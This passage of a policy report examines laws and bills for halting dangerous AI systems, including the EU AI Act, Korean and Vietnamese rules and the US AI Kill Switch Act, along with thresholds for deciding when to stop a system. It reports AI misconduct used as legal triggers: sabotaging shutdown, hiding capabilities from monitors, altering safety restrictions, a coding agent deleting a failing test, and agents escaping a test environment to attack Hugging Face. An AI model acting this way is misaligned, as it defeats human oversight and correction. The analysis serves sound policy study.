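| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Acts over many steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 | 14% |
| **All** | **506** | **126** | **80%** |

Physical harm is the exception among the types of harm, but the category covers more than cars and robots. Of its 51 technology gaps, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Another 15 involved cars, and nine involved robots. Perez had not registered this breakdown in advance, so it is more useful for forming a hypothesis than for confirming one.

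Systems that acted more independently were stopped more often. The rate was 18 per cent for non-agentic systems, 23 per cent for those that assisted a human decision and 32 per cent for those that acted on their own. Perez cannot tell whether institutions were warier of autonomous systems or those systems were more dangerous.

### How reliable the figures are

The two language models gave the same answer about what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents, and about whether a stop had been feasible in about 60 per cent. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second. They could also make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder and more serious incidents on which they had agreed, and changed the answers for five. He has no agreement figure for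 the choice between missing authority and missing technology.

The database contains only reported incidents. If an engineer notices a fault and switches the system off before it harms anyone, the case probably never enters the database, so the true share of dangerous systems that somebody stops may be higher than 20 per cent. Half the incidents date from 2024 or later, and conspicuous harms such as deepfakes are more likely to be reported than a faulty score in a bank's files.

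The largest uncertainty comes from counting deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing authority. Perez did so because he thought they mainly lacked a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. He also noted that platforms cannot reliably screen out this material beforehand, which is a reason to count it as a technical problem instead. Moving 190 of the 506 authority cases to the technology column would make the overall split equal. Technology would still be the main gap for physical harm and autonomous systems, because recoding deepfakes could only add to the technology cases.

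## What present laws and bills allow

As of December 2026, the United States has no statute designed to stop a running AI system. The European Union can force a dangerous system off its market, and South Korean officials can request an emergency shutdown, but neither power has a deadline short enough for harm that unfolds in hours. Several bills in Congress would go further. The most detailed, the AI Kill Switch Act, is still in committee.

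### Seven binding rules out of forty

Perez searched forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI for rules that let a public authority order a halt, oblige a private party to carry one out, or require developers to build in the ability to halt. Seven contain such a binding rule: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two Korean framework acts, two sets of Chinese rules on AI services, and California's AI Transparency Act.

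The share with a binding stop depends on which measures the survey counts. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which mostly concern users in distress. Without them, the share rises from 18 to 26 per cent. The survey also leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as driving. Texas, for instance, has a firmer power to stop driverless taxis than software agents, because officials must suspend, cancel or restrict an automated vehicle's authorisation when the vehicle is unsafe.

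Only the EU act, Vietnam's law and the older of the two Korean acts cover a system in operation. The other four let someone suspend a service or end a customer's licence, which may leave the system running elsewhere. No law in force covers the chips, the power supply or the servers that run an agent's program. An agent's program and the model it relies on usually run on different firms' servers, but Perez found no text that provides for halting both together.

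He also found that laws often leave the company to decide whether its own system has become dangerous enough to stop. The EU act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but does not define that phrase. None of the forty fully specifies what to preserve when a system stops, or when it may run again.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) covers high-risk systems, including programs for hiring and credit scoring. It requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. Those people work for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and no public authority may use the control.

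Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, to suspend its own use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. If one bank suspends a lending program, other banks can keep using it until they reach the same view or the provider, distributor or authority acts. The deployer also has to decide whether its own system presents a risk, knowing that it may lose business by suspending it.

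Under Article 79, a national authority first evaluates a system that appears to present a risk. If the system breaks the act's rules, the authority must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days. If the operator does not act, the authority must itself restrict or remove the system. The act defines a recall to include disabling a system, so this power can apply to systems already in use. Officials could set a much shorter deadline, but the initial evaluation adds its own delay.

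If the EU finds one member state's restriction on an AI system justified, every other member state must restrict the system too. Article 82 of the EU AI Act covers systems that follow all the rules but are still dangerous. National authorities can require the operator of such a system to remove the risk, but other countries do not automatically have to do the same.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission order a company that provides a general-purpose model to limit its supply, take it off the market or recall it. Other companies build these models into their own products. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez reads this as a power over the model's presence on the market. The Commission has no direct control over copies that are already running.

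Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also promise to keep a model off the market, or withdraw it, if its systemic risks are not acceptable. Each company decides whether its own model's risks are acceptable.

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, 2 August 2028. The powers in Articles 79 and 93 have applied since 2 August 2026, so national authorities have a procedure for removing non-compliant systems more than a year before most of the high-risk rules begin. Until then, they can use it mainly against practices the act already bans, such as most police use of live facial recognition. Article 5(3) requires a judge or independent authority to approve exceptions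 to that ban.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

Article 60 of Korea's 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization comes closest to an emergency brake. It lets the head of any central government agency require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown. The purpose must be "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", so officials can act before an accident. The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to.

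But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function. A company without one could receive a valid request, be unable to comply, and might cite that as its good cause. Because every agency head holds the power, no single office is responsible for preparing to use it, and Perez doubts that it would work in a real emergency. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The act also funds research into how the emergency shutdown could work.

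Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly between companies and officials. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Officials can also require a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting to see whether the company acts. Systems already running when the law took effect have at least a year to comply, but officials can ask operators to suspend them sooner if the systems risk serious harm.

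China wrote its rules mainly to control information. Regulators usually start with warnings and an order to correct a violation, and they can suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses or the circumstances are serious. Rules on human-like chatbots, in force since July 2026, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit the service's functions or stop it, and to store the records.

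### American law today

President Trump's Executive Order 14,409, published in June 2026, assigns AI security tasks to several departments without naming a lead or specifying who may halt a system. It provides for a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government a new model up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners, and it expressly does not require licensing. A week after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic.

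California's frontier model law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if that materially increases catastrophic risk. Neither law authorizes anyone to interrupt the model. Perez draws the same conclusion about state AI laws generally, which impose duties to report, assess or disclose. His survey of forty texts includes none from Illinois, so it is weaker evidence about that state.

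California has one binding requirement to stop using an AI system, but it concerns labelling, a much smaller problem than loss of control. The state's AI Transparency Act, in operation since August 2026, requires certain AI systems to be able to mark their output as machine-made. If a provider learns that a business customer has removed this ability, it must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours, and the customer must stop using the system. California law sets no deadline for stopping a model that has evaded its developer's controls.

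In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every modified version under their control. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would carry out a shutdown.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to the text, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the power would belong to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cyber security agency, CISA. A company would have to meet three conditions to fall under it:

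- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, or a product that contains such a system.
- It offers the system to outsiders through an online service or software connection.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

A young company could own the most capable model in the world and not be covered by the bill until the year after its sales rose sharply. The Secretary could change this, because the bill requires new definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. The bill exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

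Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue rules on shutdown capability. Each company would need to be able to stop its model from producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The government's standards for shutting a system down would be voluntary and would not be due until day 180, so companies could have to install the shutdown capability three months before they receive guidance on using it.

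The bill also lists milder measures, such as slowing the system, giving it less computing power, disabling one capability, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the ability to throttle a system as a requirement, but under the bill the Secretary only has to consider requiring it.

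### When the Secretary could act

The Secretary could issue a stop order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first. Four kinds of event count:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
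- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the files that make up the model.

The damage threshold is high, but the other three events need not hurt anyone, which could let the Secretary act before a disaster. The lack of a harm requirement also makes the last trigger very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, though programmers would not usually call that an emergency. The main safeguard is that the ordered action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Even strong evidence that an incident is about to happen would not be enough for an order.

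The bill does not count incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it is unclear whether it covers the attack that prompted it, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber test. Broadband Breakfast also points out that the test used a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems offered to outsiders. Anadolu Agency treats the attack more as a warning about future dangers than as an event that would have triggered the law. The testing exclusion arguably does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would surely rely on that phrase.

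### Deadline, penalties and appeal

The bill sets no fixed deadline for carrying out a stop. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has obeyed, all "as soon as practicable". The Secretary could presumably put a deadline in the order. In June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down its Fable model, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites.

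A company that defied an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. For a company just above the revenue threshold, 25 days at $20 million would equal a year's income from the system, but a much richer company might be able to afford it. The Secretary would have to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing before fining it, so the fine could deter disobedience but couldn't stop a system the same night. To stop the system, the Secretary could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could sue.

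An exception weakens the penalties further. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovery. Read literally, this would protect a company whose shutdown capability failed when the government ordered a shutdown, as long as the company repaired the fault in that time. The exception makes sense for a late report or a faulty log, but Congress could easily exclude emergency orders from it.

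A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order and must obey it in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so the company would have an outcome within seven days of the order. It would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

The bill sets no expiry date for an order and does not specify what a company must show before it may restart. The Secretary must report each order and the determination behind it to Congress, but need not give the company written reasons or publish any. A company could spend weeks trying to fix a fault without knowing what proof would satisfy the government.

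### The argument over the bill

Lieu argues that the law has to change because AI now not only answers questions but also takes actions, such as making financial transactions or attacking computer networks. According to Anadolu Agency, he wants the government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". Moran supports further development but wants people to remain able to control what they build. In August, Lieu called for the bill to pass within the year, saying that leading models were already hacking other companies (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

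The directive against Anthropic may be a better argument for the bill than the Hugging Face attack. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the government had used export controls against the company's new models the month before. Officials will evidently try to stop an AI system even without a law written for the purpose. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. The bill would provide some of that by naming the official, listing the triggers and giving the company a route to court, but it would be less transparent than Anthropic wanted.

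Frazier and his co-author, Lisa Klaassen, reasonably criticise unclear drafting. The Kill Switch Act specifies who decides on a shutdown, but not exactly what to turn off. "Shut down such technology" may or may not cover modified versions or copies on a customer's own servers, whereas SB 1047 expressly covered every modified version that the developer controlled. The hardest question is when a shutdown is justified, because so much ordinary misbehaviour could fit the "unintended goal" trigger.

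Other critics, including the technology-policy analyst Adam Thierer, worry that a kill switch would give the public false assurance. The law professor Thinh Nguyen explains the technical problem in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*. An agent has a language model and a harness, the program that gives the model its memory and tools. A harness can be as short as 20 to 30 lines of code and run almost anywhere. If one company cuts off its model, the harness can switch to a rival's model or a Chinese one. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to work.

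The bill is unlikely to stop every rogue agent, but a power to shut agents down can be useful even if it sometimes fails. The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's models and machines, which OpenAI could shut down. An agent that had to switch to a weaker model might also do less damage. The bill is best suited to a company's own agents and much less to a program that a stranger runs from rented servers abroad.

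Thierer also worries about misuse. An official could use the power to punish a company or favour its rival, and the June directive shows how little the government may disclose when it acts. The bill's triggers would make a baseless order harder to defend, but the Secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred and what response was proportionate, and a judge would review those decisions only afterwards. Possible measures include suspending accounts that the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service, so even after a real incident, an order might affect users who had little to do with it.

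Even a justified order could cause harm. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro, for its article *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, that work that depends on a model could be disrupted overnight if the model became unavailable. Smaller businesses may be more exposed because they are more likely to rely on the same few models. The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but does not repeat that requirement for emergency orders. The milder measures would reduce the disruption, which is a reason to make the ability to use them compulsory.

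### The other bills

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to give it a kill switch, but would let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He feared such an open-ended duty would reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House eight days later.

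Kennedy's bill would create a shutdown capability but no legal power to order a shutdown. It would help if a company wanted to stop its system and could not. OpenAI let its cyber test continue after an early security alert, and the bill would still have left that choice to the company.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking AI agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Common Dreams describes the guidelines as voluntary. The bill gives no one the power to stop an AI system, but the guidelines could still shorten the legal delay. Hugging Face stopped the July attack without knowing its source, and a reliable way to identify an agent's builder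 might have shortened the search if the attacking agents had carried the identification.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its advantages over the Kill Switch Act are that officials could act before an incident and could reach a model still in development. However, a predicted risk is harder to prove than a past incident. The bill would also set up licensed independent organisations to assess AI companies, which could give officials some of the evidence they would need.

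A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until a new department had written safety rules, and require federal approval before a company released any advanced model, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Approval before release would prevent some emergencies, but a model may become dangerous only after people connect it to new tools.

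A narrower Republican bill, the AI INSIGHT Act, would help federal agencies see which AI agents are running on agency networks and shut them off if necessary. The government already controls those networks, so it would not have to order a company to act. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* lists it among four bills that the House Homeland Security Committee announced. The Kill Switch Act is before the same committee.

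In Britain, a proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers order data centres to shut down. It also provides for drills and for a challenge in the High Court. Perez found no existing law that covers the servers and chips in a data centre, so the amendment would fill a gap. But one data centre may run many customers' systems, and shutting it down could stop hospitals' or banks' software along with the dangerous agent. Drills could reveal such dependencies before an emergency.

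None of the American bills had become law by December 2026. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it, though its prospects may then improve because Democrats won both chambers in November and Lieu will join the party's House leadership. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moran co-chairs a new cross-party caucus on AI safety, and that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte. Her version would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal one, so a state could still adopt a stronger stop power.

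### The main texts compared

| Text and status | Who decides | Trigger | Deadline for the stop | Court review | Restart rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5): applies from December 2027 at the earliest | Deployer, for its own use | Reason to think the system presents a risk | No fixed period | No official order to review | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 79: applies now | National authority | A risk, and a breach of the act | At most 15 working days after the authority's demand | National courts | None beyond correcting the breach |
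| EU AI Act, Article 93: applies now | European Commission | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | No fixed period | EU courts | None |
| Korea, Article 60: in force | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | None reported | None reported | None |
| Vietnam, Article 12: in force | Company or state agency | Serious incident | None reported | None reported | None |
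| AI Kill Switch Act: in committee | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | No fixed period | Federal appeals court, if the company files within 60 days | None |
| FRONTIER Act: under revision | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| AI Emergency Button Act: blocked from fast passage in the Senate | Company | Company's own judgement | None reported | No official order to review | None reported |

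## Setting the trigger and proving the case

Laws that use words such as "serious" and "imminent" leave officials to decide how likely a harm has to be before they stop a system. Many orders will come too late if officials wait for near-certainty, but they will shut down a lot of harmless systems if they act on every suspicion. How much evidence they should need depends on how much harm each mistake does.

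### The cost of each mistake

Suppose officials suspect that an AI agent is about to attack a payment network. Stopping the agent would cost $100 million in lost business, whether or not the suspicion is correct. If it is correct, stopping the agent would prevent $5 billion in losses from the attack. All figures in this example and its variations are illustrative.

| | The agent would have attacked | The agent was harmless |
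|---|---|---|
| Officials stop it | $100 million | $100 million |
| Officials let it run | $5 billion | Nothing |

A needless stop wastes $100 million. A missed attack costs $4.9 billion more than stopping the agent would have. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *C* the cost of stopping and *L* the avoidable loss:

> Stop if: p × (L − C) > (1 − p) × C
>
> This simplifies to: p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

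Officials should therefore stop the agent when the probability multiplied by the avoidable loss exceeds the cost of stopping. Here the threshold is a probability of 2 per cent ($100 million ÷ $5 billion).

Civil courts normally decide on the balance of probabilities, so a claim must be more likely true than not. An official who had to prove a coming attack to that standard would let the agent run even at a 40 per cent chance of attack, accepting an expected loss of $2 billion to save $100 million. The civil standard minimises expected cost only when stopping an agent needlessly costs as much as failing to stop an attack, which happens when stopping costs half as much as the avoidable loss.

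A legislature can keep the civil standard and still allow early stops if it changes what officials have to prove. For example, officials could prove on the balance of probabilities that the agent had stolen a bank's passwords, and then argue that the theft made an attack at least 2 per cent likely.

The calculation should include only losses that the order can still prevent. If $3 billion of the damage happened during the legal delay, the avoidable loss would fall to $2 billion and the threshold would rise to 5 per cent. A slow procedure therefore makes a stop both less useful and harder to justify.

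Officials may also have the cheaper option of slowing the agent down. Suppose that this would cost $10 million and prevent half the loss. It is better than doing nothing once the probability passes 0.4 per cent ($10 million ÷ $2.5 billion). A full stop costs another $90 million and prevents the other $2.5 billion, so it is worthwhile only above 3.6 per cent. If a company can slow its system, officials have reason to intervene earlier but need stronger evidence for a complete shutdown.

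A low threshold produces many false alarms even when everyone applies it correctly. If 100 of 100,000 agents were dangerous, a monitor that flagged 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 1 per cent of the harmless ones would flag 90 dangerous agents and 999 harmless ones. Only about 8 per cent of the flagged agents would be dangerous. Stopping all 1,089 would cost about $109 billion and avoid $450 billion in losses, but a regulator that stopped so many harmless agents might not keep its power for long.

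The formula's main weakness is that officials rarely know the probability, and they can make almost any stop look worthwhile by imagining a big enough disaster. For a possible loss of $1 trillion, the threshold would be 0.01 per cent, and nobody can reliably tell a risk of that size from one ten times smaller. A law could require officials to give a range for each figure, with supporting evidence. If they put the probability between 10 and 30 per cent, they should stop the agent in the example even if the lower figure is right.

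### Waiting for better evidence

Even above the threshold, it may be worth waiting a day for a test that would show whether the agent is dangerous. Suppose the agent is 10 per cent likely to be dangerous, and a dangerous agent would do $300 million of damage during that day. Stopping it now costs $100 million. Waiting costs nothing if the agent is harmless and $400 million if it is dangerous, because the cost of stopping it is then added to the damage. The expected cost of waiting is $40 million, so officials should wait. If the day's damage would exceed $900 million, they should stop the agent at once.

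A one-day halt might be better than either. If it cost $5 million and prevented the day's damage, the expected cost would be $5 million plus a 10 per cent chance of the full $100 million, or $15 million. This is the economic case for short interim orders, but it fails if even a brief interruption does serious harm, as it might in a hospital, or if the test repeatedly has to be extended by another day.

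### Damage, behaviour or capability

Officials can't calculate a probability without evidence, so a law has to specify what evidence they should look for. The law can base the trigger on damage the system has done, how the system behaves, or what tests show it could do.

| Trigger | How early it fires | What the company is likely to dispute | How it misfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | After the harm | Whether its system was the cause | Comes too late for a disastrous first accident; catches freak events that are unlikely to recur |
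| Behaviour | Often before serious harm | What the behaviour means | Catches ordinary faults; misses what nobody observes |
| Capability | Before release, if someone tests by then | Whether the test predicts real harm | Catches well-guarded systems; misses abilities that the test does not bring out |

Behaviour is often ambiguous. An agent that switches off a monitoring program may be hiding something, or it may have done so because the program was slowing its task down. The AI Kill Switch Act relies mostly on triggers based on behaviour, and its broadest one could cover both cases.

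When the trigger is a model's capability, it is hard to decide what to test. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive covered two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Perez explains that they were the same model, but Fable had classifiers, programs that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Testing the underlying model would have given the same result for both, even though Fable's users were supposed to get much less of its capability. Anthropic objected to the directive, among other things, on the grounds that nobody had shown any harm.

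A high test score alone is weak evidence that a particular system will do harm, but it can justify inexpensive precautions, such as detailed logging and a tested way to shut the system down. If a highly capable system then starts using passwords that nobody gave it, the probability of serious harm is much higher, and a short halt may be worth the disruption even before any damage occurs.

### How late the evidence reaches officials

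An AI system's operator holds most of the evidence about it. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, including events that help identify a risk. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and national authorities can ask to see them. Both duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest. Six months would have been long enough for the Medicare break-in but may be too short for a hiring program whose bias shows up only after years of decisions. An agent that does general office work may not count as high-risk.

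Officials receive incident reports without having to request them. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours.

These deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident. If Australia had had a 72-hour rule that covered the Medicare break-in, OpenAI's warning would have come by day 58 instead of day 84. The rule would not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed. Such a deadline also gives a company some reason not to look hard for incidents.

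Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to send binding requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. It sets a deadline in each request and can fine a provider that refuses or gives misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model. But it has to know enough to ask a useful question, and the provider may need days to collect the answer.

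Criminal investigators can sometimes get data faster. Under EU rules that took effect on 18 August 2026, judicial authorities in one member state can order a service provider in another to hand over electronic evidence. In emergencies that threaten life, physical safety or critical infrastructure, the provider may have as little as eight hours, according to The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026). A safety regulator without a criminal case cannot use these orders, but a stop law could set a similar deadline. Companies would need a way to pick out urgent requests, since providers in Ireland alone could receive hundreds of thousands of orders a year.

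### The Cruise suspension, October 2023

On 10 August 2023, California's utilities regulator allowed Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to run its driverless taxis in San Francisco at all hours, despite complaints that they held up traffic and emergency crews. Within weeks, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet in the city after two incidents, including a collision with a fire truck, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*.

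California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes the crash that followed. At about 9:30 pm on 2 October, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk near 5th and Market Streets, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour before stopping again.

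Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. The DMV says that the video it saw ended at the first stop and that Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, which Bloomberg News identified as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. The DMV asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, it suspended Cruise's permits with immediate effect. Cruise then halted its robotaxis across the United States, according to *Cruise Shuts Down Self-Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*.

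Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it had shown officials the complete video several times at the meeting, but the Highway Patrol backed the DMV's account. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later concluded that the company had tried to play the full video but that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. The firm also concluded that Cruise's staff had not pointed out the dragging. The DMV could have avoided much of this dispute by leaving the meeting with a copy of the video.

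The California DMV suspended Cruise because it judged the cars unsafe and found that the company had misrepresented safety information. It did not have to prove that the software was generally defective, because its standard is an "unreasonable risk to public safety" (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023), which allows it to act on a serious possibility of harm. In its order, the department concluded that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when an accident involves a pedestrian, and that the car's second movement may have made the injuries worse.

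The California DMV's separate order suspending Cruise's testing permit, also titled *Order of Suspension* (2023), cited a rule that requires immediate suspension when the safety of people on the road demands it. The suspension still took three weeks, because the DMV first had to decide that the danger was great enough.

At Hugging Face, investigators needed days to find out whose agents had attacked. In San Francisco, officials knew at once whose car it was, but the DMV didn't have the full video for 11 days and then took another 11 to suspend Cruise. If Cruise had been required to send the raw recording within a day, and the DMV had still taken 11 days to decide, the suspension would have come within 12 days.

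### Machine records in court

The DMV could suspend the permits on its own judgement. When a regulator has to persuade a judge first, the company can contest the evidence before any shutdown, and some of that evidence may be secret.

The best-known case on this problem concerned COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Eric Loomis argued that he could not properly challenge his score because the program's maker would not reveal how it weighed the information about him. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep considering such scores, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and the judge received written warnings about the score's limits. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the ruling in force. Loomis was challenging only his sentence, but anyone asking a court to shut COMPAS down would have needed the same information.

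Even the people who use a system may be unable to find out how it works. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* points out that British prosecutors who sort evidence with AI may depend on training data and ranking methods that the developer keeps confidential. A judge can let an independent expert inspect a program in confidence, but an emergency hearing may not leave enough time to arrange this.

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the machine had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing that section, and the presumption replaced it in 2000, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal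 proceedings* (2025).

The presumption contributed to the Post Office scandal. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, using false figures from Horizon, a faulty accounting system. Hundreds have since had their convictions overturned, according to Computer Weekly. A defendant who showed that Horizon might be faulty could have forced the prosecution to prove that it was working, but the Post Office and its software supplier held most of the evidence of the faults.

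A presumption that computers are operating correctly could help either side in a dispute over a stop order. A regulator might use a company's logs to show that an agent had attacked someone, and the company would have to explain why the logs were wrong. But the company could instead produce a log that showed no attack, and the regulator would have to prove that it was incomplete. The presumption already matters outside criminal trials, for instance in payment disputes, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze.

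Bringing back section 69 would not solve the whole problem. *Probable Futures Submission in Response to Call for Evidence* argues that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated now that courts receive uncertain outputs from AI models. A program that predicts reoffending can run as designed and still be wrong about many people, so proof that it was working properly would do little to show that its predictions were correct.

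The ministry collected views on reform until April 2025. It proposed to leave out material that a device merely records, such as photographs and breathalyser readings. An amendment to the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* would have reinstated section 69. The presumption remained in force on 10 March 2026, when the House of Lords was still debating the matter. Lord Beamish called it an absurdity that the law would continue to treat computer evidence as reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

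In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods, including when they rely on AI. It is unclear whether the rule applies when a party presents a program's conclusion without an expert, for example through a technician who only ran the program. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) drafted Rule 707 to apply the same reliability tests in that situation.

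The proposed rule could affect a case like the Hugging Face attack, in which the company used language models to analyse thousands of logged events. If an engineer who had only run the model presented such an analysis at trial, the government would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, the government could rely on other proof, such as tests showing a low error rate. The latest draft covers only evidence "presented at trial", so the rule might make little difference at an emergency hearing.

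Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is unlikely to take effect soon. The committee revised it in May 2026 without recommending it, and the committee above it took no action in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts at an October meeting struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that the rule was more than three years away. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole project on AI evidence, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

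The EU has done more for claimants who lack inside information. Its new Product Liability Directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. It also lets them presume that a product was defective or caused the damage when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). The company can still rebut the presumption. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made proof easier in other lawsuits, but the Commission withdrew it in February 2025 and has proposed no successor.

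The Product Liability Directive provides compensation and doesn't give anyone the power to stop a system, but it lets a court presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence the court ordered. A stop law could similarly let a judge presume that a system was dangerous if the company withheld its logs. The presumption would apply only for a short interim order, which the company could end by producing the logs. The DMV suspended Cruise partly on similar reasoning, treating the missing information as a danger in itself.

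### Records that the system cannot change

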